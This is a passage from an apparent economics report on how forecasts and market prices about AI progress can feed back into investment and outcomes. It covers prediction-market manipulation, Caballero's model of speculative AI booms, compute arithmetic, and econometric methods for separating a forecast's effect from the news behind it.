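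A speculator without information can't profit from buying in the same way. If the speculator buys at an average of 103 and the rising price leads the manager to overinvest, the company's value might fall to 95, and the speculator would lose 8 a share. Manipulators in this model therefore only push the price down. With an AI company, they would be trying to make it cancel data centres.

The same feedback can also keep genuine bad news out of the price. In another model from the survey, Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang consider a trader who has learned that a company is in trouble. If she sells short, the manager may notice the falling price and fix the problem. That would raise the shares' value and lose her money, so she may decide not to trade. An informed buyer doesn't have this worry, because a better-informed manager makes her shares more valuable.

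Someone who wants to shift a public probability may also be tempted to manipulate a prediction market. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market whose bettors had different budgets, expertise and willingness to change their minds. The simulation added a "whale", a very rich bettor with a biased view. The whale moved the price only temporarily, and by more when it held a larger share of the market's money. The distortion lasted longer when other bettors learned slowly or copied the market price.

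A temporary distortion in a market price can change a decision made before the distortion fades. In 2024, the prediction market Polymarket identified a French bettor who had staked $45 million on Donald Trump and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Smart and colleagues modelled only how such bets affect the price, and they describe the effect of prices on elections as empirically unresolved.

### Changing the outcome to win a bet

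A bettor who can influence the event itself may have a more direct way to profit. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed this problem in 2007 for prediction markets inside companies, where employees bet on results their own work affects.

Contracts on AI model releases raise the same problem. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if a company releases a new model by the end of the year. An employee who spends $3,000 gets 10,000 contracts and makes a profit of $7,000 if the release happens in time. This gives her a reason to speed up the release if she can, perhaps by approving a safety test that she would otherwise have repeated.

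The price affects whether a trader who can influence a release gains more by helping it happen on time or by delaying it. At 90 cents, $3,000 spent on contracts that pay $1 if the release happens on time earns at most $333. The opposite contracts cost about 10 cents each, so $3,000 spent on them earns about $27,000 if the release is late. The reward for causing a delay is therefore largest when the market treats an on-time release as nearly certain, which makes this feedback negative. One person can also delay a release more easily than ensure it, since it may need many people's approval but a single serious objection can stop it.

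A contract on which company's model will lead a public ranking on a given date is open to similar abuse. Staff could rush a model into the ranking before the deadline or hold it back until the day after. Whether they would do so depends on how much they can bet and what they risk if caught. According to Smart and colleagues, the prediction market PredictIt limited each trader to $3,500 per market in 2025. A trader who spent that much on contracts at 10 cents each could make a profit of at most $31,500. Some newer platforms allow eligible traders to hold positions worth millions, although an order of that size would push up the price the buyer pays.

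Trading on inside information is different because, like the engineer's notebook in the first section, it can predict the outcome without affecting it. Suppose another employee learns that the release is set for Tuesday and buys contracts on Monday. Her purchases make the price more accurate, but the model comes out on Tuesday whether she bets or not. Both employees may have broken their employer's rules, and their trades may look the same in the market's records, but only the one who hurried or delayed the release changed the progress that the market was supposed to predict.

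Suspected insider trading has already attracted lawmakers' attention. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a report in *Science* of a Polymarket trade placed shortly before US forces detained Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in 2026, and of unusual trading before airstrikes on Iran. In both cases, the suspicion is that someone traded on government secrets, not that anyone ordered a military operation to win a bet.

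A bettor might also change the payout without changing the event. Some decentralised platforms settle disputed contracts by a vote among holders of the platform's digital tokens, and Nechepurenko warns that someone with enough votes could influence the result. This could matter for AI contracts because people can disagree about whether a limited preview counts as a release.

### When a public price coordinates behaviour

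A prediction-market price can also influence people who never trade. Many donors may privately doubt that a candidate can win, but each may hesitate to abandon her without knowing what the others think. A published probability gives them all the same number and lets each assume that the others have seen it. Nechepurenko argues that such a price is most likely to coordinate behaviour under four conditions:

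- The price is public and easy to understand.
- A change in the price lasts instead of quickly reversing.
- The people who see it are trying to coordinate with one another under uncertainty.
- Outsiders regard the market as credible.

The effect should be weaker if people have more trust in polls or other signals that conflict with the price. Nechepurenko also expects donors, officials and journalists to respond much more than ordinary voters. In the terms of this report, he calls a price socially consequential if the size of the feedback coefficient multiplied by the typical movement in the price exceeds some threshold. A price has no influence if nobody responds to it, however volatile it is, or if it never moves and so gives people nothing new to respond to.

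To predict which price movements will matter, Nechepurenko proposes an index that multiplies three quantities: how much of a movement persists, how one-sided the trading is and how widely it is spread among traders. He applies it to a Polymarket contract on a Trump victory in 2024. After Trump's June debate with Joe Biden, the contract rose about 11 cents, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. It also rose about 11 cents after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, but that time it kept the whole gain. The index is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt, so he predicts that the second movement had much more influence.

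These scores are rough. He judged how one-sided the trading was from other researchers' descriptions. He lacked data on how widely positions were spread, so he assumed they were equally widely spread for every event. He also didn't compare the scores with what donors or officials later did, so the index is still untested as a measure of influence.

If people choose which market to follow by its fame, the price that most affects the outcome may not be the most accurate forecast. Nechepurenko cites a study of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle, in which PredictIt's markets were right 93% of the time, Kalshi's 78% and Polymarket's 67%, although Polymarket was the most widely quoted. Another study, which tested whether someone could have made money by betting on each forecast, found that prediction markets used information better than statistical models based on polls.

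The hardest question is whether any of these prices changed what happened. Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw from the race rose from about 19% before the debate to about 50% the next day, and he withdrew in July. Nechepurenko plays down the signal because the price movement after the debate soon reversed, but that happened in the contract on Trump's victory, while the odds of withdrawal kept rising through the following day.

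Even a lasting movement wouldn't show that the market influenced Biden's decision. Donors and party leaders had watched the same debate as the traders, and they could also draw on polls, news reports and private conversations. Nechepurenko concedes that the available evidence can't show whether the market hastened the withdrawal, or by how much. To find out, researchers would need something that moved the odds without changing Biden's actual prospects, such as bets placed at random, which a later section discusses.

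## Could optimism about AI pay for the progress it expects?

High share prices can speed up AI progress only if they lead companies to build more, and someone has to give up something to fund that building. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the MIT economist Caballero (2026) asks whether a boom that rests on too much optimism could still leave the economy permanently larger. He describes a case in which AI share prices are too high and later fall, but the data centres they financed stay in use. The usual debate, over whether AI shares are worth their price or are a bubble, leaves out this possibility.

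His paper is pure theory, and its central result changed during 2026. The July 2026 revision has three building blocks.

### How a boom could lower interest rates

The first block links share prices to investment. Economists use the letter *q* for the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. Companies build more data centres when investors value them at well above their building cost. In the July version's numerical example, the capital stock stays constant when *q* is about 1.13 and grows by 3.8% a year when *q* is 10% higher.

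The second block is AI. Normally each extra machine adds less than the last, because the same number of workers must operate more machines. AI capital does workers' tasks, so installing it is like hiring more workers, and for a while the return on capital stops falling. The AI's owners receive the income from this work. The return starts falling again once AI reaches a capacity limit, which could reflect shortages of data or power, or companies' inability to use more AI.

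The third block is saving. Workers in the model spend all their wages, while owners save more as they grow richer because they value wealth for its own sake. The long-run real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* / (1 + *θW*)

where *W* is the owners' wealth, *ρ* is their impatience and *θ* is how much they value wealth in itself. As *W* rises, owners accept a lower return, so the economy can hold more capital, which makes them richer still. Caballero, Farhi and Hammour, in *Speculative Growth*, proposed the general idea in 2006: an expansion can lower the long-run cost of capital. Their examples of how this might happen included government surpluses and saving from abroad.

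### The low-capital and high-capital states

The capital stock can stay constant if each unit earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return that owners require. With these three blocks, that can happen at three different sizes of the capital stock. The parameters of the July example imply these values:

| | Low state | Threshold | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
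| Real interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Wage (low state = 100) | 100 | 101.2 | 103.5 |
| Workers' share of income | 66.7% | 65.0% | 62.3% |

The economy can't stay at the threshold for long. With correct pricing, an economy with less capital than the threshold returns to the low state, and one with more moves to the high state. Each unit of capital earns about 6% less in the high state than in the low one, but owners still hold it because they have come to accept a lower return. The ratio *q* is 1.13 in both states, so even a successful boom ends with a fall in *q*, although total market value stays higher because there is more capital.

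### Why the timing of the correction matters

Even if the high state can sustain itself, far-sighted investors can't take the economy there from the low state, because the capital stock can't jump overnight the way share prices can. If investors in the low state paid a higher price for shares, the price would have to keep rising to give them the return they require, and the investment it caused would eventually leave owners nothing to consume. Investors who foresee this won't pay the higher price, so the economy stays in the low state.

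Leaving it takes a mistake. Suppose investors believe that AI capital will earn 5 percentage points a year more than it really will. They bid up its price and companies invest. Each year's returns disappoint them, and the belief fades according to

*x*ₜ = *x*₀ / (1 + *ht*)

where *x*₀ is the initial belief, *t* is time in years and *h* is how fast investors learn at the start. Meanwhile the boom needs less and less optimism, because the wealth from each new unit of AI capital lowers the return that owners require. In the July example, the minimum belief is about 0.3 points in the low state and zero at the threshold. The boom succeeds if capital reaches the threshold before the belief falls below this shrinking minimum.

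Caballero works out two paths that start with a belief of 5 points. When *h* is 0.05, the belief takes 20 years to halve, and capital crosses the threshold in time. Share prices then settle at the level that suits an economy with plenty of capital, and the economy reaches the high state. When *h* is 1, the belief halves in one year, and the boom fails because the belief doesn't last, even though it started at about 17 times the minimum. Share prices drop, and the capital stock shrinks back to its starting level. Caballero also proves that if investors learn fast enough, no belief his model allows can complete the transition.

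Rising share prices don't themselves pay for the extra investment. If the market value of AI companies rises by $100 billion, their owners are richer on paper, but nobody has made more chips. In the model, owners pay for the investment by consuming less. Their demand for funds pushes the interest rate up during the boom, and the rate falls below its old level only later. The risk-free rate rises by about half a point in the calibration in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which a later section covers. Owners never receive the extra 5 points they expected. Workers are better protected, since wages in the model never fall below their starting level even if the boom collapses.

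So the optimism is self-fulfilling for the capital stock, which grows because of it, but the forecast of returns is as wrong at the end as it was at the beginning.

### From shared confidence to a useful mistake

In Caballero's January 2026 version, an economy starting from the low state could follow either of two price paths, and investors' expectations could be correct on either one. If everyone expected the boom, they bid up prices, companies invested, and the boom arrived. This resembles the earlier example of AI spending, in which either forecast, $200 billion or $800 billion, would come true. Which path the economy took depended only on what investors expected one another to believe.

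That meant a change in investors' mood could end the boom halfway, even if nothing had changed about AI. Lower prices would cut investment, and the smaller capital stock would then justify the pessimism. In the July version, by contrast, a boom collapses because the evidence fails to support investors' belief. Once capital has passed the threshold, correct pricing allows only the high path.

The result changed between Caballero's draft of 13 May, which still relied on coordinated beliefs, and his draft of 11 June, which already required a temporary overvaluation. This is probably partly because the versions treat owners' spending differently. In the January version, owners followed a simplified rule that tied their consumption to their wealth, including paper gains. In the July version, they can consume only what is left after investment, so a boom competes with their consumption. In the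 abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research website in November 2026, Caballero keeps the July result and writes that the outcome depends on both the size and the duration of the optimism.

In the January model, a trusted forecaster could start the boom by predicting it, and so turn out to be right. In the July model, however, a forecaster who told investors the truth about returns would leave the economy in the low state.

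### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Caballero called the January version "a possibility argument", and he says that the July numbers aren't calibrated to real magnitudes. The high state has 3.5 times as much capital as the low state in the January example, but only a third more in the July one. A price 10% above its long-run level makes capital grow by about 29% a year in the January example and 3.8% in the July one. A later section covers measurements of the link between AI valuations and investment.

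Much of the result depends on the assumption about saving. If owners don't value wealth for itself (*θ* = 0), the interest rate doesn't fall as they grow richer and, except by coincidence, the economy has just one long-run state, so a temporary boom has no permanent effect. AI must also be able to do enough work before it reaches its capacity limit, so that the interest rate can fall far enough while the return on capital holds steady.

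AI must also be profitable, but not too profitable. In the July example, a 2% rise in productivity across the economy would remove the low state, and the boom would need no optimism. A 3% fall would remove the high state, and optimism could then have no lasting effect. With a larger AI capacity, productivity could fall further before the high state disappeared, but the example shows that a small change can leave a model with one long-run state instead of two.

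Other simplifications affect the timing. All owners share the same belief, so no sceptic sells to them or bets against them. Nobody borrows, so no lender can force a company to stop building. Investors also learn at a speed that doesn't depend on how much they have built. In reality, they would probably learn faster from a larger build-out, because they soon see whether customers will pay for each new data centre. Faster learning would make a successful boom less likely.

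### If the spending fails

A crash in AI shares wouldn't show that the technology had failed. The economists Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi made this point about earlier technologies in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). As Caballero summarises their theory, investors who are learning about a new technology can drive prices up and later down, even if the technology is real. Caballero also assumes that investors learn in this way, but adds a lasting effect on saving and capital. If AI shares doubled and then halved, an analyst couldn't tell from share prices alone which theory was right. She would also need to know whether the capital stock stayed larger and interest rates stayed lower afterwards.

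Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, expects a crash too, but he thinks it will leave little of value. Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, exempts specialised AI tools for fields such as protein science, which need far less computing power. His target is the more than $5 trillion that he expects companies to spend over five years on data centres for general-purpose language models. He gives four reasons why it won't pay off:

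- Customers won't pay enough, Chinese competition will push prices down, and the cost of running the models is rising faster than revenue.
- Companies will have to borrow heavily to buy chips that may be obsolete within two or three years.
- Shortages of workers, materials and grid connections will delay construction.
- More chips and data are already bringing smaller improvements, and language models will remain unreliable.

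The first reason defeats Caballero's argument only if AI capital earns too little to cover its own wear, because he already assumes that investors in the boom will be disappointed. The second reason makes such low earnings more likely. In the July example, capital loses 5% of its value a year. If it lost 8% and nothing else changed, AI capital wouldn't earn enough to replace itself and the high state would disappear. Chips that last three years lose value much faster than that. This doesn't refute the theory, because buildings and power lines last longer and a more productive technology could sustain faster wear. But the lasting gain depends on how much of the investment goes into long-lived assets.

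Storm also counts what else the money could have bought, such as factories, roads and a better electricity grid. In Caballero's model the owners give up only their own consumption, so the boom doesn't crowd out other useful projects.

### What extra money buys in time

Even a successful boom in this model produces more AI capital but not better AI. Each unit does the same amount of work at the end as at the beginning. Connecting money to progress requires a further step. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a chain in which finance enables infrastructure, infrastructure shapes capability, and capability makes higher productivity possible but doesn't guarantee it. The paper presents this chain as a conceptual framework and doesn't estimate the links.

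A simple calculation gives a sense of the size of the first two. Assume that the computing power used to train the largest models grows fivefold each year, and that developers have to reach some fixed amount of it. If spending is 25% higher from now on, and computing power rises in proportion, they reach the target sooner by

ln(1.25) / ln(5) = 0.139 years, or about 1.7 months

The extra money saves little time because computing power is already growing so fast. At fivefold growth a year, the industry would have had 25% more computing power in less than two months anyway. The same money would save 2.4 months if growth were threefold a year, and 3.9 months if it were twofold.

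The calculation also gives a rough feedback coefficient. Suppose a new forecast puts the target 12 months earlier than people had expected, and companies respond by spending 25% more. The target then arrives 1.7 months earlier, so *b* is about 0.14, meaning the extra spending produces about a seventh of the speedup that was forecast. To bring the target forward by the full 12 months, companies would need five times as much computing power at the new date as they would otherwise have had.

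A lasting rise in the growth rate does much more. The table compares the one-off increase of 25% with a change from fivefold to 6.25-fold growth every year:

| Time to the target at fivefold growth | Saved by a one-off 25% rise | Saved by 6.25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 months | 1.5 months |
| 3 years | 1.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 10 years | 1.7 months | 14.6 months |

In the ten-year case, optimism funds more than enough progress to justify a forecast that moved the date by a year. But by the time companies reached the target, they would need about seven times the computing power they would otherwise have had, and investors would have to keep financing ever larger increases. Caballero's successful boom is closer to the one-off case, since it permanently raises the level of capital but not the rate of growth.

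### What weakens the loop

Extra money may buy less computing power than the calculation assumes. If the added demand raised chip prices by 10%, a 25% increase in spending would buy only about 14% more computing power and save just under a month. If chipmakers couldn't increase production at all, each extra chip one developer bought would leave one fewer for the others, and the industry's total wouldn't change.

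Storm puts the lead time for building a very large data centre at about two years and thinks it could grow to seven or more, so money that investors commit to a new site today can't help developers reach a target 18 months away. Delays like the one that held back Microsoft's spending also weaken the boom in Caballero's model, because investors keep learning while they wait for the capital.

Computing power has diminishing returns under Sarma and colleagues' power law, so an extra 25% improves performance only slightly. It still brings that improvement forward by 1.7 months, as long as computing power keeps growing fivefold a year. Diminishing returns matter because they make that growth harder to justify to investors.

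Storm makes the stronger claim that beyond some point, more data and chips can't fundamentally improve language models. If he is right, extra money won't help reach targets beyond that point any sooner. His evidence includes a June 2025 paper in which Apple researchers found that leading models failed completely once puzzles became complex enough. Models have kept improving since then, so the case for rising costs looks stronger than the case for a fixed ceiling.

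Accounting for better algorithms could reduce or increase the estimated time saved. If they made each chip three times as effective every year, on top of the fivefold growth, the same 25% would save only one month, because progress would already be faster. But researchers use computing power to test new algorithms, so extra chips could also speed up that work.

Finally, investors can lose confidence before companies have built enough. They may even sell a company's shares because it plans the spending that, in theory, their optimism should encourage. Meta's shares fell 11% in October 2025 after it reported record revenue, and Storm attributes the fall to Mark Zuckerberg's plan to increase AI spending "aggressively". A loss of confidence does more damage when equipment ages quickly. If all investment stopped for three years, the economy in Caballero's July example would lose about 14% of its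 capital. If chips become obsolete as fast as Storm expects, the same pause would leave the AI industry with buildings and power connections but few chips worth running.

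## How can the effect of a forecast be separated from the news behind it?

The feedback coefficient of 0.14 in the previous section came from an assumption about how fast computing power grows. To measure such a coefficient instead, an economist has to compare outcomes after high and low forecasts. But forecasters publish different numbers mostly because they know different things, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

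### The bias in a simple regression

We can split a forecast into two parts. The first is news, *s*, which covers everything the forecaster knows that will affect the outcome anyway, like the engineer's unpublished training run in the first section. The second is unrelated variation, *n*, which covers her temperament, her mood that week and any misprints:

*f* = *s* + *n*

Let the true feedback coefficient be 0.2, so that the outcome is

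*y* = 0.2*f* + *s* + *e*

where *e* is everything else that affects the outcome and has nothing to do with the forecast. This is the straight-line model again, with *s* + *e* in place of *a*, and with every quantity measured from its own average. Suppose that *s* has a variance of 4 and *n* a variance of 1, and that the two are unrelated. The variance of the forecast is then 5.

An analyst who fits a line through many forecasts and outcomes gets a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the forecasts. The covariance is

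Cov(*f*, *y*) = 0.2 × Var(*f*) + Cov(*f*, *s*) = 0.2 × 5 + 4 = 5

so the slope is 5 / 5 = 1.0, five times the true effect. The other 0.8 comes from the news.

A slope of 1.0 is also what a good forecaster hopes to see, since it means that outcomes are on average one point higher when her forecasts are one point higher. But someone who mistook the slope for the effect of her forecast would conclude that raising the forecast by one point would raise AI progress by one point, when it would actually raise it by a fifth of a point.

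An analyst can control for the news by measuring it and including it in the regression. With a perfect measure of *s*, the estimated effect is exactly 0.2, the true value. If the measure has an error with a variance of only 1, the estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.64, still more than three times the true value. For AI, the news that outsiders can't measure probably includes some of the most important facts, such as the results of internal tests and the terms of unsigned contracts.

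Now suppose that the analyst can observe *n*. She can compare outcomes after forecasts that were accidentally high with outcomes after forecasts that were accidentally low. One point of *n* raises the forecast by one point and the outcome by 0.2 points, so the ratio recovers the true effect:

Cov(*n*, *y*) / Cov(*n*, *f*) = 0.2 / 1 = 0.2

Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. For any instrument *z* that has nothing to do with *e*, the estimate tends towards

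0.2 + Cov(*z*, *s*) / Cov(*z*, *f*)

A good instrument therefore has to move the forecast and be unrelated to the news, which makes the top of the fraction zero. If a tenth of the news leaks into the instrument (*z* = *n* + 0.1*s*), the estimate rises to 0.49. Leaks bias the estimate more when the instrument is weak, because the bottom of the fraction is then small.

### Why it doesn't help that the forecast came first

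The fact that a forecast came before an outcome does not by itself show that the forecast affected it. In 1969, the economist Clive Granger proposed a formal test based on this kind of timing. One series, *f*, "Granger-causes" another, *y*, if past values of *f* improve a prediction of *y* that already uses past values of *y*.

A forecast will usually pass this test if the forecaster knows anything. If we set the true effect in the example to zero, the slope is still 0.8, because the forecast contains news that hasn't yet shown up in the outcome. The engineer's notebooks would pass too, even though nobody else read them.

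The test can also miss a real effect. A forecaster might publish last year's growth in AI spending as her forecast each year, and investors might respond to it with a coefficient of 0.2. Her forecast would add nothing to a prediction that already uses past growth, so the test would find no Granger causality. Her influence would look like momentum in the spending itself.

An outcome can't have caused a forecast made before it. But a plan for the outcome can come before both, as with Amazon's forecast of its own spending.

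### Optimistic mission chiefs

To use an instrument, researchers need forecasts that differ for reasons unrelated to the news. Beaudry and Willems (2022), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found such differences in growth forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the economies of its member countries. The IMF has a team for each country, and the team's leader, called the mission chief, strongly influences the country's growth forecast. Mission chiefs move between countries every few years, and some are consistently more optimistic than others.

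In the 2018 working-paper version of the study, Beaudry and Willems collected the IMF's October forecasts since 1990 for all 189 members and identified the mission chief in about 80% of cases. They found 705 chiefs, 475 of whom had led teams in more than one country. They estimated each chief's optimism from his or her average forecast error, after allowing for the country and the year. To keep a country's own history out of its instrument, they used only the chief's forecasts for other countries. For a chief who had worked on Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, the figure they used for Rwanda came from Albania and Thailand alone.

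Chiefs who were too optimistic about other countries also tended to be too optimistic about the new one. If a chief's forecasts elsewhere had been one point a year too high, the three-year forecast for the new country tended to be about 0.1 points too high. The link is probably weak because a few forecasts in two or three countries reflect a chief's luck as much as her temperament.

The countries that happened to get optimistic chiefs had more recessions. Overestimating average growth by one percentage point raised the probability of a recession in the third year by 14 to 17 percentage points. When Beaudry and Willems added a second instrument, based on how optimistic the whole team's one-year forecast had been, the effect fell to about 8 percentage points, which is still large given that countries in the sample were in recession about 25% of the time. *The downside of great expectations*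 (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, reports that overestimating growth by one percentage point a year lowered growth three years later by about one percentage point.

The forecasts were self-defeating on that horizon, but they may have been self-fulfilling over a shorter one. In a separate test, Beaudry and Willems followed countries after their growth forecasts rose. Growth was faster for about two years and slower from the fourth year on, while public and private debt built up. They also cite earlier research on "false announcements" in the United States, where officials published a figure for national output and later revised it down. These announcements, which are similar to the misprints in the first section, raised economic activity soon afterwards.

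The same test is relevant to the previous section's question of whether optimism can leave something useful behind. After growth forecasts rose, investment fell as a share of the economy. People seem to have responded to the good news mostly by consuming more, whereas Caballero's successful boom requires owners to consume less and build more. This evidence comes mainly from developing countries and from forecasts of general growth, so we can't infer from it what AI investors do, but it is a reason not to assume that optimism leads to more capital.

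The estimate rests on two assumptions. The first is that the IMF doesn't send its optimists to countries heading for economic trouble. Beaudry and Willems argue that it couldn't, because it would need to know which countries were about to have a recession. It had predicted only 24% of recessions a year ahead.

The second assumption, that a mission chief affects the economy only through the forecast, is harder to accept. Mission chiefs also advise governments on their budgets, and an optimist might recommend more borrowing whatever the published forecast. Beaudry and Willems think it implausible that a chief's personality could matter except through the forecast. As support, they cite their finding of no effect in advanced economies, where governments have many other forecasts to choose from. But those governments also depend less on the IMF's advice, so an effect that worked through advice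 could be absent there too.

The instrument is also weaker among emerging and developing countries, where the effect should be strongest. In the full sample, a standard test rejects agreement between the two instruments at the 5% level when the regression has no control variables (*p* = 0.037), but not when it has them (*p* = 0.17).

Finally, the published coefficients give the effect of one point of forecast error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, so they aren't values of *b*. If raising a forecast by one point lowers growth by half a point over the same years, the error rises by 1.5 points, and the effect per point of error is only a third of a point. When feedback is negative, such a coefficient therefore understates the effect of changing the forecast.

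### Shares that mutual funds had to sell

Market prices need a separate instrument because traders anticipate the outcome when they set them. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets: The Impact of Prices on Takeovers* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2012) examines whether a low share price makes a company more likely to receive a takeover bid. Earlier studies had found only a weak link. One reason is that traders who expect a bid push the price up in advance, so the most likely targets don't look cheap. The news behind the price therefore masks part of the price's effect, and a simple regression underestimates that effect.

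The instrument relies on investors' withdrawals from mutual funds. A fund facing large withdrawals has to sell shares, which can lower the price of a company that has nothing wrong with it. In their 2011 manuscript, Edmans and colleagues took funds whose investors had withdrawn at least 5% of the assets and calculated how much of each company's stock the funds would have sold if they had cut every holding by the same proportion. They used these hypothetical sales instead of the real ones because a manager who chooses what to sell may know something about the company. They also excluded funds that specialise in one industry, because a slump in technology, for example, could cause both withdrawals from technology funds and a wave of takeovers.

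They applied this method to 6,555 bids made between 1980 and 2007. For each company they measured a discount, the amount by which its market value fell short of that of successful companies in the same industry or with similar characteristics. Without the instrument, an increase in the discount from fairly small (the lower quartile) to fairly large (the upper quartile) raised the yearly probability of a bid by between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. With the instrument, the increase was about 7 points, more than the average company's probability of a bid, about 6%. Prices also recovered within about two years of the hypothetical sales, as they should if the companies had been sound all along.

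Other researchers adopted the method to study corporate investment, research spending, dividends and much else. Then Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, showed that the measure depends on the share's price change during the quarter, which it was supposed to exclude. Its numerator values the hypothetical sales at the share price at the start of the quarter, while its denominator, the dollar value of all trading in the shares that quarter, depends on later prices.

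In an invented example, funds have to sell 1,000 shares of a company that starts the quarter at $100 a share, and investors trade 10,000 of its shares in all. If the price stays at $100, the measure is $100,000 divided by $1 million, or 10%. If bad news halves the price on the first day, the measure is $100,000 divided by $500,000, or 20%. The funds have to sell the same number of shares as before, but the company appears to be under twice as much pressure because the instrument now partly reflects the news.

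Once Wardlaw removed the stock's own return from the measure, withdrawals barely lowered prices, prices did not later recover, and many published results no longer held. The corrected measure contains less news, but it is also so weakly related to prices that it is of little use for estimating the effect of a price change.

Wardlaw notes that two groups of researchers partly answered an earlier version of the critique. In *The Information in Asset Fire Sales* (2022), Huang, Ringgenberg and Zhang split funds' trades into those expected if managers scaled down all their holdings proportionally and those that managers chose to make. They found information about companies only in the second kind. This gives some support to the instrument's use of hypothetical sales, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the measure, which lies in what the sales are divided by.

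Berger (2022), in *Selection Bias in Mutual Fund Fire Sales*, separately objected that managers don't sell in proportion. They avoid selling shares that are hard to trade, which tend to belong to companies performing badly. The hypothetical sales therefore assign heavy selling pressure to weak companies whose shares the funds mostly kept. In Berger's simulations, this doubles the estimated effects, and she concludes that researchers should re-evaluate many recent studies.

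Even with a clean instrument, researchers must account for companies responding to their own share prices. Wang (2025), in *Estimating Investor Demand Elasticity with Endogenous Firm Responses*, found that when money unexpectedly flowed into funds, companies' share prices rose and the companies issued more shares. The new capital made the companies more valuable, which explained part of the price rise. A researcher who attributed the whole rise to outside pressure would overstate that pressure.

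Given Wardlaw's and Berger's criticisms, the 7-point estimate is weak evidence, so it doesn't settle the earlier disagreement over whether the stock market is a sideshow.

### Changes in volatility

The effect of a forecast can still be separated from the news behind it when nobody can observe the unrelated variation, if that variation is clearly larger at some times than at others. In the table, the variance of *n* rises from 1 to 5 while everything else in the example stays the same.

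| | Quiet period | Noisy period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the news | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Variance of unrelated variation | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Variance of the forecast | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Covariance of forecast and outcome | 5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Regression slope | 1.0 | 0.64 | |

The slope is wrong in both periods, but the news adds the same 4 to the covariance in each, so that contribution cancels when we subtract one period from the other. The analyst can then find the true effect without identifying which forecasts were too high. The change in the covariance divided by the change in the variance is 0.8 / 4, or 0.2.

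Rigobon and Sack (2003) used this idea in *Measuring the Reaction of Monetary Policy to the Stock Market* to study how the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, responds to share prices. A fall in share prices may lead the Fed to cut interest rates, but a rise in interest rates also makes share prices fall, so the correlation between the two mixes both effects. The Fed's response can help make the market's prediction wrong. If share prices fall because investors expect lower profits, and the Fed reacts by making borrowing cheaper, profits may not fall after all.

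Rigobon and Sack (2003) took daily share prices and short-term interest rates from 1985 to 1999 and grouped the days by how volatile shares and rates had recently been. When the stock market was unusually volatile, most of the joint movement of shares and rates came from rates responding to shares rather than the reverse. By comparing how the two moved together in different periods, they estimated that a 5% fall in the S&P 500 raised the probability of a quarter-point interest rate cut by about a half, and that a 5% rise raised the probability of a quarter-point increase by the same amount.

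This method works only if the Fed responds in the same way in calm and turbulent periods, and if its own surprises don't become more volatile when the stock market does. Both assumptions look doubtful in a crisis. The data include 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20% in one day. A central bank may respond differently to a crash of that size than to four separate falls of 5%. Frightened investors also buy short-term government debt, which lowers its interest rate even if the central bank does nothing.

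For AI forecasts, the more likely problem is that news and noise increase together. These forecasts vary most after a surprising model release, when there is a lot of both real news and excitement. If the variance of the news in the example rose from 4 to 6 in the noisy period, the method would give 0.53 instead of 0.2.

### Narrow time windows

Another way to keep out other news is to look at a period so short that hardly any arrives. An event study does this by comparing prices just before and just after a dated announcement. Many things affect interest rates over a year, but in the half hour around a central bank's announcement, almost all of the movement comes from the announcement.

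Nakamura and Steinsson (2018), in *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, applied this to scheduled Federal Reserve announcements between 2000 and 2014. They measured how interest-rate futures moved from 10 minutes before each announcement to 20 minutes after it. Because the futures price just before the announcement already includes what traders expect, the change captures only the surprise. After an unexpected rate increase, interest rates adjusted for inflation rose almost as much as ordinary interest rates, even several years ahead, while expected inflation hardly changed.

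Economists also raised their growth forecasts after surprise interest rate increases, even though higher rates discourage borrowing and would be expected to slow growth. Nakamura and Steinsson's explanation is that the announcement reveals information. If the Fed raises rates more than expected, people may infer that it thinks the economy is strong, and become more optimistic themselves. Using a narrow window around the announcement excludes other news but not this information.

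Bauer and Swanson (2023) interpret the same pattern differently in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*. Economists' growth forecasts come from monthly surveys, so changes in them are measured over a much longer period than half an hour. If good economic data come out between two surveys, the Fed may raise rates by more than markets expected, and economists may raise their forecasts in response to the same data. On this account, nobody learns much from the Fed. The two explanations differ on where the news came from, but both mean that the surprise wasn't pure *n*.

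The problem is worse for a published forecast than for a change in interest rates, because a forecast's whole purpose is to provide information. Suppose the investors in the example understand it perfectly. When a forecast comes out one point higher than they expected, they infer that 0.8 points of the surprise are probably news and that publication itself will add 0.2. They raise their expectation of the outcome by 1.0, and prices move to match within minutes. An analyst with a perfect half-hour window would therefore measure the same 1.0 that the simple regression gave. The analyst could tell that the forecast moved prices, but not how much of the movement reflects progress that would have happened anyway.

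An announcement that contained no news would isolate the effect of the forecast itself. The closest real example is an error that people believe for a while, as with the US output figures that officials later corrected. Researchers can also give people different forecasts at random, as in the experiments in the next section.

Narrow windows are also too short to capture a forecast's effect on investment. Share prices respond in minutes, but companies take months to change their budgets and years to build data centres, and by then much other news has arrived. A researcher can measure the forecast's effect on prices in a short window and then estimate the effect of prices on investment separately, but the second step needs an instrumental variable or some other research design to isolate that effect.

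### What a prediction model's records can reveal

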